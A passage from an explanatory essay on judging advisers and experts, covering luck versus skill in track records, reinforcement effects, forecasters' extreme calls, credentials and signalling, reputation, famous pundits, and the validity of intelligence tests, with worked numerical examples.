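For instance, suppose cautious fund managers earn 6% a year on average with a standard deviation of 5 points, and bold ones earn 4% with a standard deviation of 20. In a given year, almost 10% of the bold managers earn more than 30%, but fewer than one in a million of the cautious ones do (calculated, assuming normally distributed returns). A client who hires the manager with the highest return that year will get a bold one, and should expect to earn two points a year less than with a cautious one. The risk shows in the bad years, since about 11% of bold managers lose more than a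 fifth of their clients' money in a given year. It therefore helps to look at how much a manager's results vary, provided the record is long enough to include some bad years.

Some risks stay hidden for longer. A strategy might earn 0.8% in most months but have a 1% chance each month of losing everything. It loses money on average, yet 55% of the managers who follow it will go five years without a losing month (calculated). Neither shrinkage nor a test of hit rates would reveal this risk. The client has to ask what the manager was holding and what would have happened to it in a crash.

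### When more success means less skill

Top performers can be very able even when luck helped put them at the top. A simulation in the CFA Institute's *Extremely Successful Extremely Lucky* (2022) gives each of 10,000 investors a random skill score and a random luck score between 0 and 100, and success is 95% skill and 5% luck. The most successful investors are also very lucky, and the article concludes that luck dominates at the extremes. But the ten best would have an average skill score above 99, as well as an average luck score above 90 (calculated). So many investors have nearly perfect skill that luck determines the order among them, and those at the top are still the right people to hire.

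The top performers can be less skilled than those just below them when a lucky success makes further success more likely, as Denrell and Liu (2012) showed in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. In their first model, people succeed or fail in each of 50 rounds, and they differ both in skill and in how strongly each result affects the next. Someone of average skill can keep winning after a lucky start if that effect is strong. The people with the most wins therefore tend to be those whose results depend most on the previous one, and the most skilled are more common slightly further down the ranking.

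Suppose half of a group of advisers are skilled and get 70% of calls right, while the other half get 50% right. Each makes ten calls. For half of the advisers at each skill level, the calls are independent. For the rest, the first result determines the other nine, as might happen if an early success brought in so much business that later failure was impossible. Among advisers with exactly nine successes, 93% are skilled, because only those whose calls are independent can get exactly nine. Among those with ten, only 59% are skilled, because nearly all of them needed to be right only once.

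The result holds only if the client doesn't know which kind of adviser he is judging. If he knew that the calls were independent, ten successes would mean a 97% chance of skill, a higher chance than nine successes would give. Denrell and Liu (2021) acknowledge this limit in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*. The 2012 argument doesn't apply to an industry where everyone knows that reinforcement is strong.

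The tendency of success to bring more success is well documented. In the Music Lab experiment, published by Matthew Salganik and colleagues in 2006, separate groups could download the same 48 songs from a website. When the site displayed popular songs prominently, a song of medium quality took an early lead in one of eight groups and became the most popular there. In later field experiments, researchers gave money, good ratings, awards or endorsements to people picked arbitrarily, and all four kinds of help increased their later success. However, larger gifts did not help much more than small ones, which suggests that an advantage gained by luck does not always keep growing.

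Chengwei Liu has also looked for the reversal in the American pop charts, using 8,297 acts from 1980 to 2008. Acts with a top 20 hit typically reached only between 40 and 45 with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next position. Ordinary regression to the mean would bring the top acts down but still leave them ahead of the others, so this is some evidence for the stronger claim. Some range of positions will always come out best in a search of old data, so the evidence would be more convincing if the same range also did best in charts from after 2008.

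Incomes show a milder version of the pattern. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol, in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), compared the earnings of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the cognitive test for military service. Ability rose strongly with pay at first, but levelled off above about €60,000 a year, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. This fits the idea that luck matters more at the top, but doesn't prove it, because high earners may have other valuable qualities that the test missed, or may have chosen better-paid careers.

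The reversal can also occur at moderate levels of success. Denrell and Liu's 2021 paper covers markets where buyers care about both quality and popularity. A poor product that gets an early lead ends up moderately popular, while a good one without such a lead may sell less. Moderate popularity can then indicate lower quality than slightly worse sales would. They found this pattern in ticket sales and audience ratings for action and adventure films, but not for dramas, which open in fewer cinemas and depend less on an early push.

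In many trades, these doubts about success don't apply. Thinkers50's *The winner shouldn’t take it all* limits the doubt to exceptional success and says that in the middle range, people who perform better are probably more able. A client has most reason to prefer the runner-up when the winner's result is extreme and early success could have brought the winner better opportunities. If the result of a dentist's tenth filling doesn't depend on how the first one turned out, the client should choose the dentist with the best record.

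### Forecasters who called the crash

People are often famous because of a correct prediction. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. As with shrinkage, a sensible forecaster who gets a striking piece of evidence moves only part of the way towards it, because extreme events are rare and most striking evidence is partly noise. Forecasters who overreact make extreme predictions much more often, so they are more likely to have predicted an extreme event when one does occur, as Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*.

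Suppose a crash happens in five years out of a hundred. A careful forecaster predicts one of the five and raises one false alarm. A reckless one predicts a crash in 30 of the years and is right twice. If the two types are equally common, two-thirds of correct crash predictions come from reckless forecasters. Yet the reckless forecaster has been wrong in 31 years (28 false alarms and three missed crashes), and the careful one in only five. The careful forecaster's next crash prediction has a 50% chance of being right, and the reckless forecaster's has about a 7% chance.

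Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on three years of interest-rate and inflation forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. They called an outcome extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who more often made extreme predictions when the outcome was extreme had larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53. One of them was Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when most of the panel expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans manufacturer, who said he couldn't keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55, according to Warwick Business School.

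A reviewer on the investment site Daily Speculations objected that the data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that the correlation was bound to appear because people whose forecasts are often far from the average tend to have large errors. The first objection is fair, because three years contain few independent surprises. The second partly restates Denrell and Fang's explanation, but it does limit what the correlation shows. Among economists who make the same number of extreme predictions, those who get more of them right may well be the better forecasters. A client who can see all of an economist's forecasts can check the average error directly, so he doesn't need to treat a bold success as a warning.

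One later success of Sohn's is also weak evidence of skill. The Wall Street Journal named him among the five economists whose January 2024 forecasts of four indicators came closest to the actual figures for that December. But an economist with a one-in-twelve chance of a top-five place each year would have an 82% chance (calculated) of getting at least one in twenty years.

Some extreme forecasts may be deliberate. Mitchell and Pearce studied interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts from the same newspaper panel and found that most of the economists could not beat a simple rule that expects no change. Their results are also consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions. An independent consultant can gain from being the only one who was right, and may lose little if nobody notices a wrong forecast. But people who aren't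 seeking attention also make forecasts that are too extreme. Halperin and Mazlish found that even average survey forecasts from 89 countries tend to be too high when they are unusually high and too low when they are unusually low. A client can apply shrinkage to the forecasts themselves as well as to estimates of the forecasters' skill.

### Success after an early failure

Early success can make later success easier, and early failure can make it harder, so recovering from an early failure may be impressive. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, introduce this idea with two venture capital managers. Robin's fund backs a successful start-up in its first three years, becomes well known, attracts many promising founders and does well again. Grace's fund has no successes in its first three years, so she then has to choose from weaker start-ups, but she still finds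 several that do very well. After six years the two funds have the same value.

Whether Grace is the better choice depends on how failure affects good and bad managers. In the paper's simplest model, half the managers are high-quality. They succeed 60% of the time in the first period, compared with 40% for the others. After a success, these chances rise to 70% and 59.5%. After a failure, high-quality managers still succeed 50% of the time. The table shows what happens as low-quality managers become less likely to succeed after a failure.

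| Low-quality manager's chance of success after a failure | Chance of high quality after two successes | Chance of high quality after failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63.8% | 52.6% |
| 20% | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| 5% | 63.8% | 87.0% |

In the last row, a good manager is ten times as likely as a bad one to succeed after a failure, so such a success is strong evidence of quality. Robin's second success is weak evidence, because almost anyone who has succeeded once has a good chance of succeeding again. Grace's failure still counts against her. If the client had to decide after three years, Grace would have a 40% chance of being a high-quality manager and Robin a 60% chance.

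The order can matter in the opposite way. If failure holds everyone back equally but success mainly helps able people, someone who succeeds and then fails has wasted a good opportunity. Such a "one-hit wonder" can have lower expected ability than someone who failed twice.

Denrell and colleagues found the underdog pattern in both hockey players and songs. Among Canadian players who reached the National Hockey League, those whom the junior league had initially passed over scored more points and earned higher salaries than those it had selected. Survivorship may explain part of this difference, because the comparison leaves out the rejected players who never reached the top league. The Music Lab songs are better evidence, since the same songs had different luck in different groups. Among songs that reached the same market share, those that were unpopular at first were better than those that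 had an early lead.

A client can treat an adviser's recovery from losses as evidence of skill only if he knows how hard the recovery was. An adviser who rebuilt his business after losing his backers has shown more skill than one whose wealthy family covered the losses.

### Whether good results last

The most direct test for skill is whether people who do well in one period also do well in the next. The best group will keep part of its lead if skill explains some of the differences, and will be average next time if luck explains them all. The correlation between results in the two periods is the consistency in the shrinkage formula.

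Investment funds do poorly on this test. S&P Dow Jones Indices regularly publishes scorecards that follow funds from the top quarter of their category, and it has typically found that few stay there for several years, as one would expect from luck alone. If 400 funds start in the top quarter and the order is random every year, about six will stay there for the next three years (calculated), so evidence of skill would require more than six to stay.

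Eugene Fama and Kenneth French thought short records were too noisy to rank funds by, so they used longer ones in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010). They simulated thousands of versions of the American share-fund industry in which no manager had any skill, then compared the spread of results with that of real funds between 1984 and 2006. Few managers seemed skilled enough to cover their funds' costs. But when Fama and French added the costs back in, the best and worst funds differed from the rest by more than luck would explain. So some managers seem to have skill, but their investors get little of the benefit.

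One reason may be that success attracts money. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that investors keep adding money to a skilled manager's fund until it is too large for him to invest as profitably as before. His later returns would then be ordinary even though he was skilled. Whether a record reflects skill or luck hardly matters to an investor choosing a fund, because past returns are a poor guide to future ones, but it does matter to someone who wants the manager's opinion.

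The Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists including Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, found by contrast that forecasters' accuracy tended to persist. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events in a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Each year the researchers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between forecasters' results in one year and the next. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year, they say, whereas only about 2% would have if accuracy had been pure luck.

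The researchers put superforecasters into teams with one another, which probably improved their later forecasts, so the 70% overstates how often they would have stayed at the top alone. Still, the tournament was a good way to detect skill because the volunteers answered many questions and stated their confidence, and the researchers scored every answer. A forecaster can also be right about an election even if everybody else is too, whereas a fund manager has to outguess the other investors who set the price.

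Lasting success is the best evidence of skill when past success can't cause later success. A volunteer's reputation doesn't affect who wins an election, but Robin's brings her better start-ups, so two good periods in a row are weaker evidence of her ability.

### What happens when everyone follows the best record

Copying successful people is still usually sensible. They may have been luckier than others, but on average they are also better, unless risk or reinforcement has distorted the results. Even with a consistency of only 0.2, as in the 25-call record above, the adviser with the better of two records will be the more skilled one 65% of the time (calculated assuming that skill and luck are normally distributed), so a client with no other evidence should choose that adviser.

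The odds can worsen when the advisers themselves follow whoever has done best. In *Track Records*, Huang models this with records that are complete, accurate and visible to all. A group of scientists tries to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates her beliefs, and gives some weight to the views of the colleagues who have best predicted past tosses. The scientists differ in how accurately they process evidence, how much weight they give to colleagues, and whether they consult only the top 5% or up to half of the group.

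Huang compared this with a version in which the scientists rated one another but formed their beliefs alone. Averaged over 600 runs, the scientists who consulted the best performers were less accurate than those who worked alone, and respect was a much less reliable guide to which of them was most accurate. In early rounds, some scientists have good records through luck, and their mistakes spread because everybody listens to them. Later the records contain more information, but by then the scientists agree so closely that the records barely distinguish them. If the true rate of heads is 70%, telling someone who believes 70% from someone who believes 72% would take about 13,000 tosses (calculated by the same standards as the 150 calls above). Huang notes that picking out the best scientist would bring little benefit by then anyway.

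When Huang made the scientists wait for 50 tosses before consulting anyone, following the best records greatly improved their accuracy. The trouble in the original version was therefore that they started consulting each other too early. Making half the scientists choose their colleagues at random also helped, but less, because some then listened to people with poor records. Both remedies are hard to apply, because new evidence may be expensive or slow to arrive and no scientist has a reason to volunteer for the random half. In a more optimistic 2022 model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, people learn slowly whom to trust, and unreliable people end up consulting reliable ones. Huang attributes the difference partly to that slowness, which gives early luck less time to spread.

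*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) studies a setting where success itself is hard to measure. In its 2,301 simulations, simulated scientists collected data about an artificial world and built theories as small neural networks. They could judge a theory only by how well it fit their data, while Louis and Dubova could also test it against the true state of the world. The simulated scientists almost always overrated their theories, and by a wider margin in more complex worlds.

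When scientists copied apparently successful theories more strongly, their theories looked better on average but were very slightly worse in true quality. The effects were much larger at the extremes, where the worst quarter of theories improved (a correlation of 0.36 with the strength of copying) and the best quarter got worse (−0.57). Scientists who all borrow from the same leaders soon discard bad theories, but they also stop exploring alternatives that might have led to a better one. Even in groups that were good at recognising the best theories, the top quarter had a median error of 87.5 when copying was strong, compared with 67.7 in groups that copied without regard to success.

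Both the coin and the artificial world in these simulations are much simpler than real research. A real scientist can often test a rival's theory on fresh data before adopting it, which the simulated ones could not do. The case for copying also largely holds for a client with one decision to make, since he mostly wants to avoid bad advice and the worst theories did improve. The results matter more to an organisation that relies on a panel of advisers and wants to know which is best. It should ask each adviser for a forecast before he hears what the others think, and keep those first answers as his record. If it records only the answers advisers give after consulting one another, someone who copies well will soon look as skilled as the person he copies.

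## What degrees, titles and fame say about judgement

Most clients never see a record long enough to separate skill from luck, so they rely on other people's opinions of the adviser: a university gave him a degree, a professional body licensed him, colleagues defer to him, and journalists call him. A credential shows that its holder met a standard in a particular field at a particular time. A chemistry doctorate from 1990, for example, shows that a few examiners approved one piece of chemistry research more than thirty years ago. Its value to a client depends on which candidates the examiners would have failed, what the chemist has done since, and whether the client's question is about chemistry.

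### A degree that teaches nothing

A degree can be good evidence of ability even if students learn nothing from it. The economist Michael Spence explained this with his model of *signalling*, in which people reveal a hidden quality by doing something that wouldn't be worth the effort for those who lack it.

Suppose that half of all job applicants are able and worth £200,000 to an employer over several years, while the others are worth £100,000. Employers can't tell them apart, and competition makes them pay what they expect a worker to be worth. A degree improves nobody's work. It costs an able student £40,000 in fees, time and effort, and a less able one £120,000, because he needs extra years and finds them miserable. If employers pay graduates £200,000 and everyone else £100,000, able students gain £60,000 by taking the degree, and the others would lose £20,000. Only the able enrol, and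 employers find that graduates really are worth more. The same thing happens whenever

cost to the able < rise in pay < cost to the less able.

The arrangement can be wasteful. If 80% of applicants were able, employers who ignored degrees would pay everyone £180,000, which is more than the £160,000 an able graduate has left after paying for his degree. But an able student can't skip the degree on his own, because employers would assume he was less able.

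A degree becomes a weaker signal of ability as it gets easier for less able students. If the cost to them fell to £90,000, some would enrol, until one graduate in ten was less able and graduate pay had dropped to £190,000 (calculated). If it fell to £30,000, and the cost to able students fell below that, everyone would enrol and employers would learn nothing from the degree. Costs also vary for reasons unrelated to ability. A rich family can pay for tutors and retakes, while an able student from a poor family may be unable to afford the fees. The lack of a degree is therefore weak evidence against someone who never had the chance to take one.

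A degree provides training as well as evidence of ability, and a client who hires an engineer to design a bridge benefits from both. When the training has little to do with the client's question, the degree is useful only as evidence of the traits that make studying easy. An investor can infer from a fund manager's doctorate in physics that she is clever and persistent, but not that her predictions about share prices are well calibrated.

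### Feedback and licences

Credentials are better evidence of good judgement in fields where people soon find out that they were wrong. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) gives weather forecasting as an example of a field where judgement improves with experience. The forecast has the forecaster's name on it, and within days everyone can see whether it was right. A diplomat who recommends sanctions may wait ten years for a result and will never see what would have happened without them. A qualification in diplomacy may therefore show mainly that its holder knows what his teachers believed.

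What the examiners tested also matters. In *Epistemic neighbors*, Watson (2022) points out that some credentials, such as those for estate agents and hospital ethics consultants, test knowledge but not the ability to practise or give advice.

A regulator that can withdraw licences can keep removing incompetent advisers after they pass the exam. Suppose that 10% of new licence-holders are incompetent, and that each year the regulator strikes off 20% of the incompetent and, by mistake, 1% of the competent. After five years, fewer than 4% of the remaining licence-holders would be incompetent. Universities almost never revoke a degree because a graduate gave bad advice, so if 10% of new graduates were incompetent, about 10% of them would still be incompetent degree-holders five years later. The benefit of licensing depends on complaints reaching the regulator, and clients complain only about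 mistakes they notice.

In medicine, researchers can compare credentials with what happens to patients. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 studies of doctors' experience and quality of care. Doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure in about half the studies, and did better on any measure without a later decline in only two. Many of the studies measured knowledge or adherence to guidelines, which may matter less than whether patients survive. But a 2017 study by Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues found a similar pattern in deaths among older Americans in hospital. After adjustment for differences between patients, 10.8% died within 30 days if their doctor was under 40, and 12.1% if the doctor was 60 or over. There was no such difference among doctors who treated large numbers of patients. Patients choosing a doctor therefore learn more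 from how often a doctor treats their condition and how that doctor keeps up with new research than from how long ago the doctor qualified.

### Early selection by elite institutions

A place at a famous school or university is a credential that people earn very early in their careers and mention for decades. It shows that they outperformed others of the same age, partly on test scores. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well early success predicts later success, using data on more than 34,000 adult top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and chess players. It reports that the best young performers and the best adults are nearly 90% different people.

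The figure combines two others. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18% later did so as seniors, and 28% of senior internationals had also been junior internationals. So for every 100 junior internationals there are about 64 senior ones, and 18 people are in both groups. That makes 146 different people, of whom 18, or 12%, competed internationally at both levels.

Early success still predicts adult success, since a junior international has about 49 times the odds of other young athletes of reaching senior level. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes are junior internationals, and that 180 of them and 440 of the other 99,000 succeed as adults. These numbers fit both findings (calculated). Most of the adult stars come from the larger group, even though each member of it has less than half a per cent chance of succeeding.

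Güllich and colleagues report that, of the people who graduated from an elite American university or are in the top 5% of earners, 85% are in only one of those groups. If each group makes up about 5% of the population, these figures imply that roughly a quarter of the elite graduates are top earners, five times the rate in the whole population. Some of that advantage may come from the contacts and job offers that the university's name brings, and a high salary is only an indirect sign of good judgement.

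Among people who all reached a high level, however, the most successful were sometimes behind the others early on. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less impact early in their careers than nominees who never won. The world's top three chess players had lower ratings at 14 than those who later ranked fourth to tenth, though this comparison includes only 24 players. Güllich and colleagues suggest that future champions practised several disciplines when young, which helped them find the one that suited them and made them better learners. Another possible reason is that early stars get better coaching and more chances, so people who reach the same level without this help are more able, like the underdogs in Canadian ice hockey.

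Güllich and colleagues conclude that institutions looking for future world-class performers should not select the top early performers. Their evidence doesn't quite support this. In the example, an academy that chose the 1,000 junior internationals would get 180 who succeeded as adults, while one that chose 1,000 of the other athletes at random would get about four. To do better, an academy would need a rule that finds a group in which more than 18% succeed. For a client, elite admission is useful evidence about a 22-year-old adviser with no record, but it adds little when he is choosing between two 50-year-olds with long careers to examine.

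### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace. Later he claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested this and found no effect, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses him as an example of an expert passing judgement in a field where he lacks competence.

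Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Someone who realises that she lacks either has a reason to be less confident, unless she can defend her confidence. One defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. That would be reasonable about astrology, but outsiders often dismiss fields they don't understand. Another is that her own evidence settles the question, but then she has to explain why the debate continues.

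Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills carry over between fields. In a 1941 version of a classic experiment, schoolboys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Their knowledge transferred, but to almost the same task. Ballantyne takes the wider research to show that there are obstacles to transferring skills between fields, and that people often think they have done it when they haven't. Even when an expert's skills transfer, she has to learn the other field's evidence.

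Ballantyne accepts that many questions belong to no single field, and calls them *hybridized*. Working out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and hardly anyone is an expert in all four. He suggests that an expert ask a colleague from another relevant field to test her answer. Watson thinks that much of this crossing between fields is not trespassing. A blood specialist might reject a cancer specialist's plan for a bone marrow transplant because the patient can't absorb enough food, without claiming to know more about cancer. And a family doctor may properly tell patients that there is no evidence that vaccines cause autism, even though she isn't an epidemiologist.

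Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, also defend some trespassers, but only those who know whom to defer to and take those people's opinions very seriously. Noahpinion, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, objects that Ballantyne hasn't shown that trespassing does more harm than good overall. That may be right, since outsiders sometimes bring new ideas. But a patient who follows a single outsider bears the whole risk himself, even if a society can benefit from a hundred outsiders' ideas when only one proves correct.

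A client mainly needs to know whether an expert is passing on the specialists' view or overruling it. The family doctor passes on what epidemiologists have found, so her patients are relying on the epidemiologists. Köhler overruled the epidemiologists in the German debate about diesel. According to *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, judges and jurors can often tell from a witness's credentials and record when he is testifying outside his expertise.

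### Reputation among colleagues

A client who can't judge an adviser's credentials may ask other people in the adviser's field whom they rate highly. Burgman and colleagues tested such ratings on 123 experts in medicine, epidemiology, ecology and related fields, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After brief introductions, the participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they and the others would answer questions about their subject. They then answered five to ten factual questions, some about results not yet published. They answered first alone, then again after seeing the other participants' answers and, in most workshops, discussing them.

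The participants largely agreed about who was expert. More experienced people got higher ratings in every workshop, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. But ratings had no statistically significant correlation with the accuracy of people's answers in any workshop, in either round. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the most accurate experts is to test them.

Reputation predicted accuracy slightly better in their results than this suggests. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and a handful of questions measures accuracy only roughly. Averaging the six correlations, with more weight given to larger workshops, gives reputation a validity of about 0.18 in both rounds (calculated). A client who chose the higher-rated of two experts would then get the more accurate one about 56% of the time (calculated, assuming normal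 distributions). The client could do better by asking several experts. After the participants had seen one another's answers, the group's average was about as accurate as its most highly regarded member, or more accurate, with one narrow exception.

*Predicting Experimental Results* measured how well academics forecast the outcomes of experiments. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and researchers with more citations were no more accurate than those with fewer. The average of five forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

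Neither study implies that a layperson would have done as well. The participants had already been selected in several ways, and Burgman and colleagues say that experts' estimates within their own field are generally better than laypeople's. Expertise may therefore matter a good deal, even if eminence among experts matters little.

### Famous forecasters

The best-known evidence about fame comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2017, first published in 2005), which draws on about twenty years of forecasts. *Signs of the Times*, in the Journal of Accountancy, gives the total as 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics.

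Jason Collins explains the method in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election, and the experts divided ten points among the answers according to how likely they thought each one was. Tetlock scored both calibration and *discrimination*, which measures how well a forecaster separates what happens from what doesn't. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, ten of which occur, is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the ten that occurred from the ninety that didn't.

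The experts, most of whom had doctorates, barely beat a rule that gave each answer the same probability. They did no better in their own specialities than outside them. Simple rules that projected recent trends beat the experts, and formal statistical models did better still. Swedroe reports in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs* that having a doctorate, long experience or access to classified information made virtually no difference, and that the most famous forecasters made the worst forecasts.

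Famous forecasters can be less accurate than obscure ones even if fame harms nobody's judgement, because journalists choose whom to interview. Suppose that 20 of 100 forecasters are bold and right 60% of the time, while the other 80 are cautious and right 70% of the time. If television producers invite half of the bold ones but only a tenth of the cautious ones, the forecasters on television will be right 64% of the time and the rest 69%. Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Hedgehogs make better television because they are more certain, but they also learn less from being wrong. After a surprise, they changed their minds by only 19% of the amount they should have under the laws of probability, compared with 59% for foxes.

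The Berkeley undergraduates Tetlock tested did far worse than the experts. His results therefore don't support ignoring experts altogether, although CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) might give readers that impression. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that it is unfair to compare experts with a method that gives every answer equal probability, because Tetlock asked only hard questions and offered only sensible answers. The experts would have looked better if he had included questions that seem easy to a specialist, such as whether an economy would grow a millionfold next year. The objection is weaker against the comparison with simple extrapolations from past figures, which were still more accurate than the experts.

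*The trouble with experts* (*Critical Review*, 2010) objects more broadly that Tetlock's methods severely underestimate the value of experts, who have useful information and advice on many areas of policy. Tetlock himself says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that political experts are very good at asking questions and imagining possible futures. A minister could sensibly ask a famous diplomat what might go wrong at a summit, then ask someone else how likely each problem is.

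Viewers would find it hard to tell how accurate a pundit is. Metaxas and a co-author went through 32 hours of Australian political television broadcast before two elections and found only 20 forecasts that could have turned out false, because most pundits heavily qualified what they said. They judged 13 of the 20 correct. If each forecast had a 50% chance of being correct, random guessing would do at least as well 13% of the time (calculated).

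### Confidence as a cue

Confidence is often the only cue a listener has. Its usefulness depends on how often incompetent people show it too. Suppose half of a group of advisers are competent, and 60% of the competent ones and 20% of the incompetent ones sound certain. An adviser who sounds certain then has a 75% chance of being competent. If the incompetent ones learn that certainty wins clients and start to sound certain as often as the competent ones, the chance falls to 50%. Confidence is therefore safest to rely on when an adviser loses something by being confidently wrong, as a weather forecaster does but a television pundit usually doesn't.

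Knowledge can make people too confident. In Tetlock's study, expertise in a subject raised forecasters' confidence more than their accuracy. A little knowledge improved forecasts, but he found that "we reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly" (quoted in Menand, *Everybody's an Expert*). A specialist can think of more reasons for her view than a newspaper reader can, and each one makes her surer. If she doesn't look as hard for reasons against it, she will end up more certain than she should be.

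The American presidential election of 2016 shows how much the degree of confidence can matter. Tetlock says that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning, and the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. She lost, but the first group had given that outcome a 30% chance, 6 to 15 times what the others gave it. One election can't show who is well calibrated, but a client who compared only the predicted winners would miss this difference.

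Asking an adviser's colleagues may not correct for his confidence. In the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, people's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with the ratings others gave them, even though many participants had only just met. They may all have been judging by the same degrees and years of experience, or they may have taken one another at face value. Either way, the others' ratings were not independent evidence, and by Goldman's rule such opinions should add little to what the adviser thinks of himself.

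### Whether top performers give better advice

An adviser can deserve his reputation and still be no better than others at helping people improve. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested this in *Tips From the Top* (2022), a series of studies with 8,693 participants. In most of the studies, people played Word Scramble, a game that gave them 60 seconds to find as many words as possible in a grid of letters. Players said they would strongly prefer advice from the best performers.

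In the main study, 100 people played six rounds and then wrote advice for future players. The best performers thought they had written the best advice. After their first round, 2,085 new players received either advice from a randomly chosen adviser or no advice. Players improved after receiving advice, but those advised by the best performers improved no more than those advised by others. A study with darts gave similar results.

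The players nevertheless rated the top performers' advice as more helpful, even though they knew nothing about who had written it. To find out why, two assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study coded the advice for seven features, including how authoritative and how articulate it was. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice* reports that only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was. The top performers made more suggestions, but advice with more suggestions didn't work any better.

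Levari and his co-authors offer several explanations. People who do something very well may no longer notice the basics, so a gifted baseball player might not think to mention grip and balance to a beginner. They may also be poor at explaining what they know, or may give more advice than anyone can use at once. If the last explanation is right, the extra advice might have helped players who had weeks to try it. The researchers didn't test this, as Young (2022) notes in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*.

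The finding is about advice on how to do something, so people can still prefer the more accurate adviser when they want a diagnosis or a forecast. A billionaire may be unable to teach anyone to invest, but his opinion of a particular share could still be worth having. Someone who wants to learn should ask how the adviser's previous pupils got on, including those who gave up, and shouldn't be impressed by a long list of tips.

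## What intelligence and test scores say about judgement

An adviser's degree depends partly on what his family could afford and on who examined him, whereas everyone who takes an intelligence test gets the same questions. Psychologists have spent about a century comparing intelligence test scores with later job performance. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of this research and estimated the correlation between general mental ability scores and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.31. Researchers have measured job performance more often than any other outcome, though it is not the same as good judgement.

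### What the two figures mean

If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, someone in the top half on the test has a chance of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of also being in the top half on performance. This comes to 67% at a validity of 0.51 and 60% at 0.31 (calculated), against 50% for a useless test. The formula also gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants will be the better worker. At 0.31, a client who always picks the higher scorer will therefore pick the worse worker four times in ten.

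*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* calls it misleading to square a correlation to show how little it explains (0.31 squared is only about 10%), and recommends looking at concrete consequences. For a test, the consequences depend on how many choices someone uses it to make. If a firm hires the top-scoring tenth of a large pool every year, its average recruit would perform better than 71% of the applicants if the test's validity is 0.31, and better than 81% if it is 0.51 (calculated). A client who needs one adviser gets only somewhat better odds of choosing a good one.

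### Allowing for the applicants nobody hired

Researchers can measure job performance only among people who were hired. If an employer hired only high scorers, the workers' scores will lie close together, and the test will seem to predict little about their performance. This effect is called *range restriction*, and most of the gap between 0.51 and 0.31 comes from differences in how researchers corrected for it.

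The raw correlation behind the 0.51 was only 0.28. Supervisors had supplied most of the performance ratings, and two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree. If their ratings correlate at about 0.6, dividing by the square root of 0.6 removes the effect of this noise and raises 0.28 to 0.36. The correction for range restriction then turns a correlation r into

U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²),

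where U is the spread (standard deviation) of the applicants' scores divided by the spread of the workers' scores. John Hunter had estimated in 1983 that workers' scores were only 67% as spread out as applicants', which makes U about 1.5 and brings the validity to 0.50, close to the published figure (calculated).

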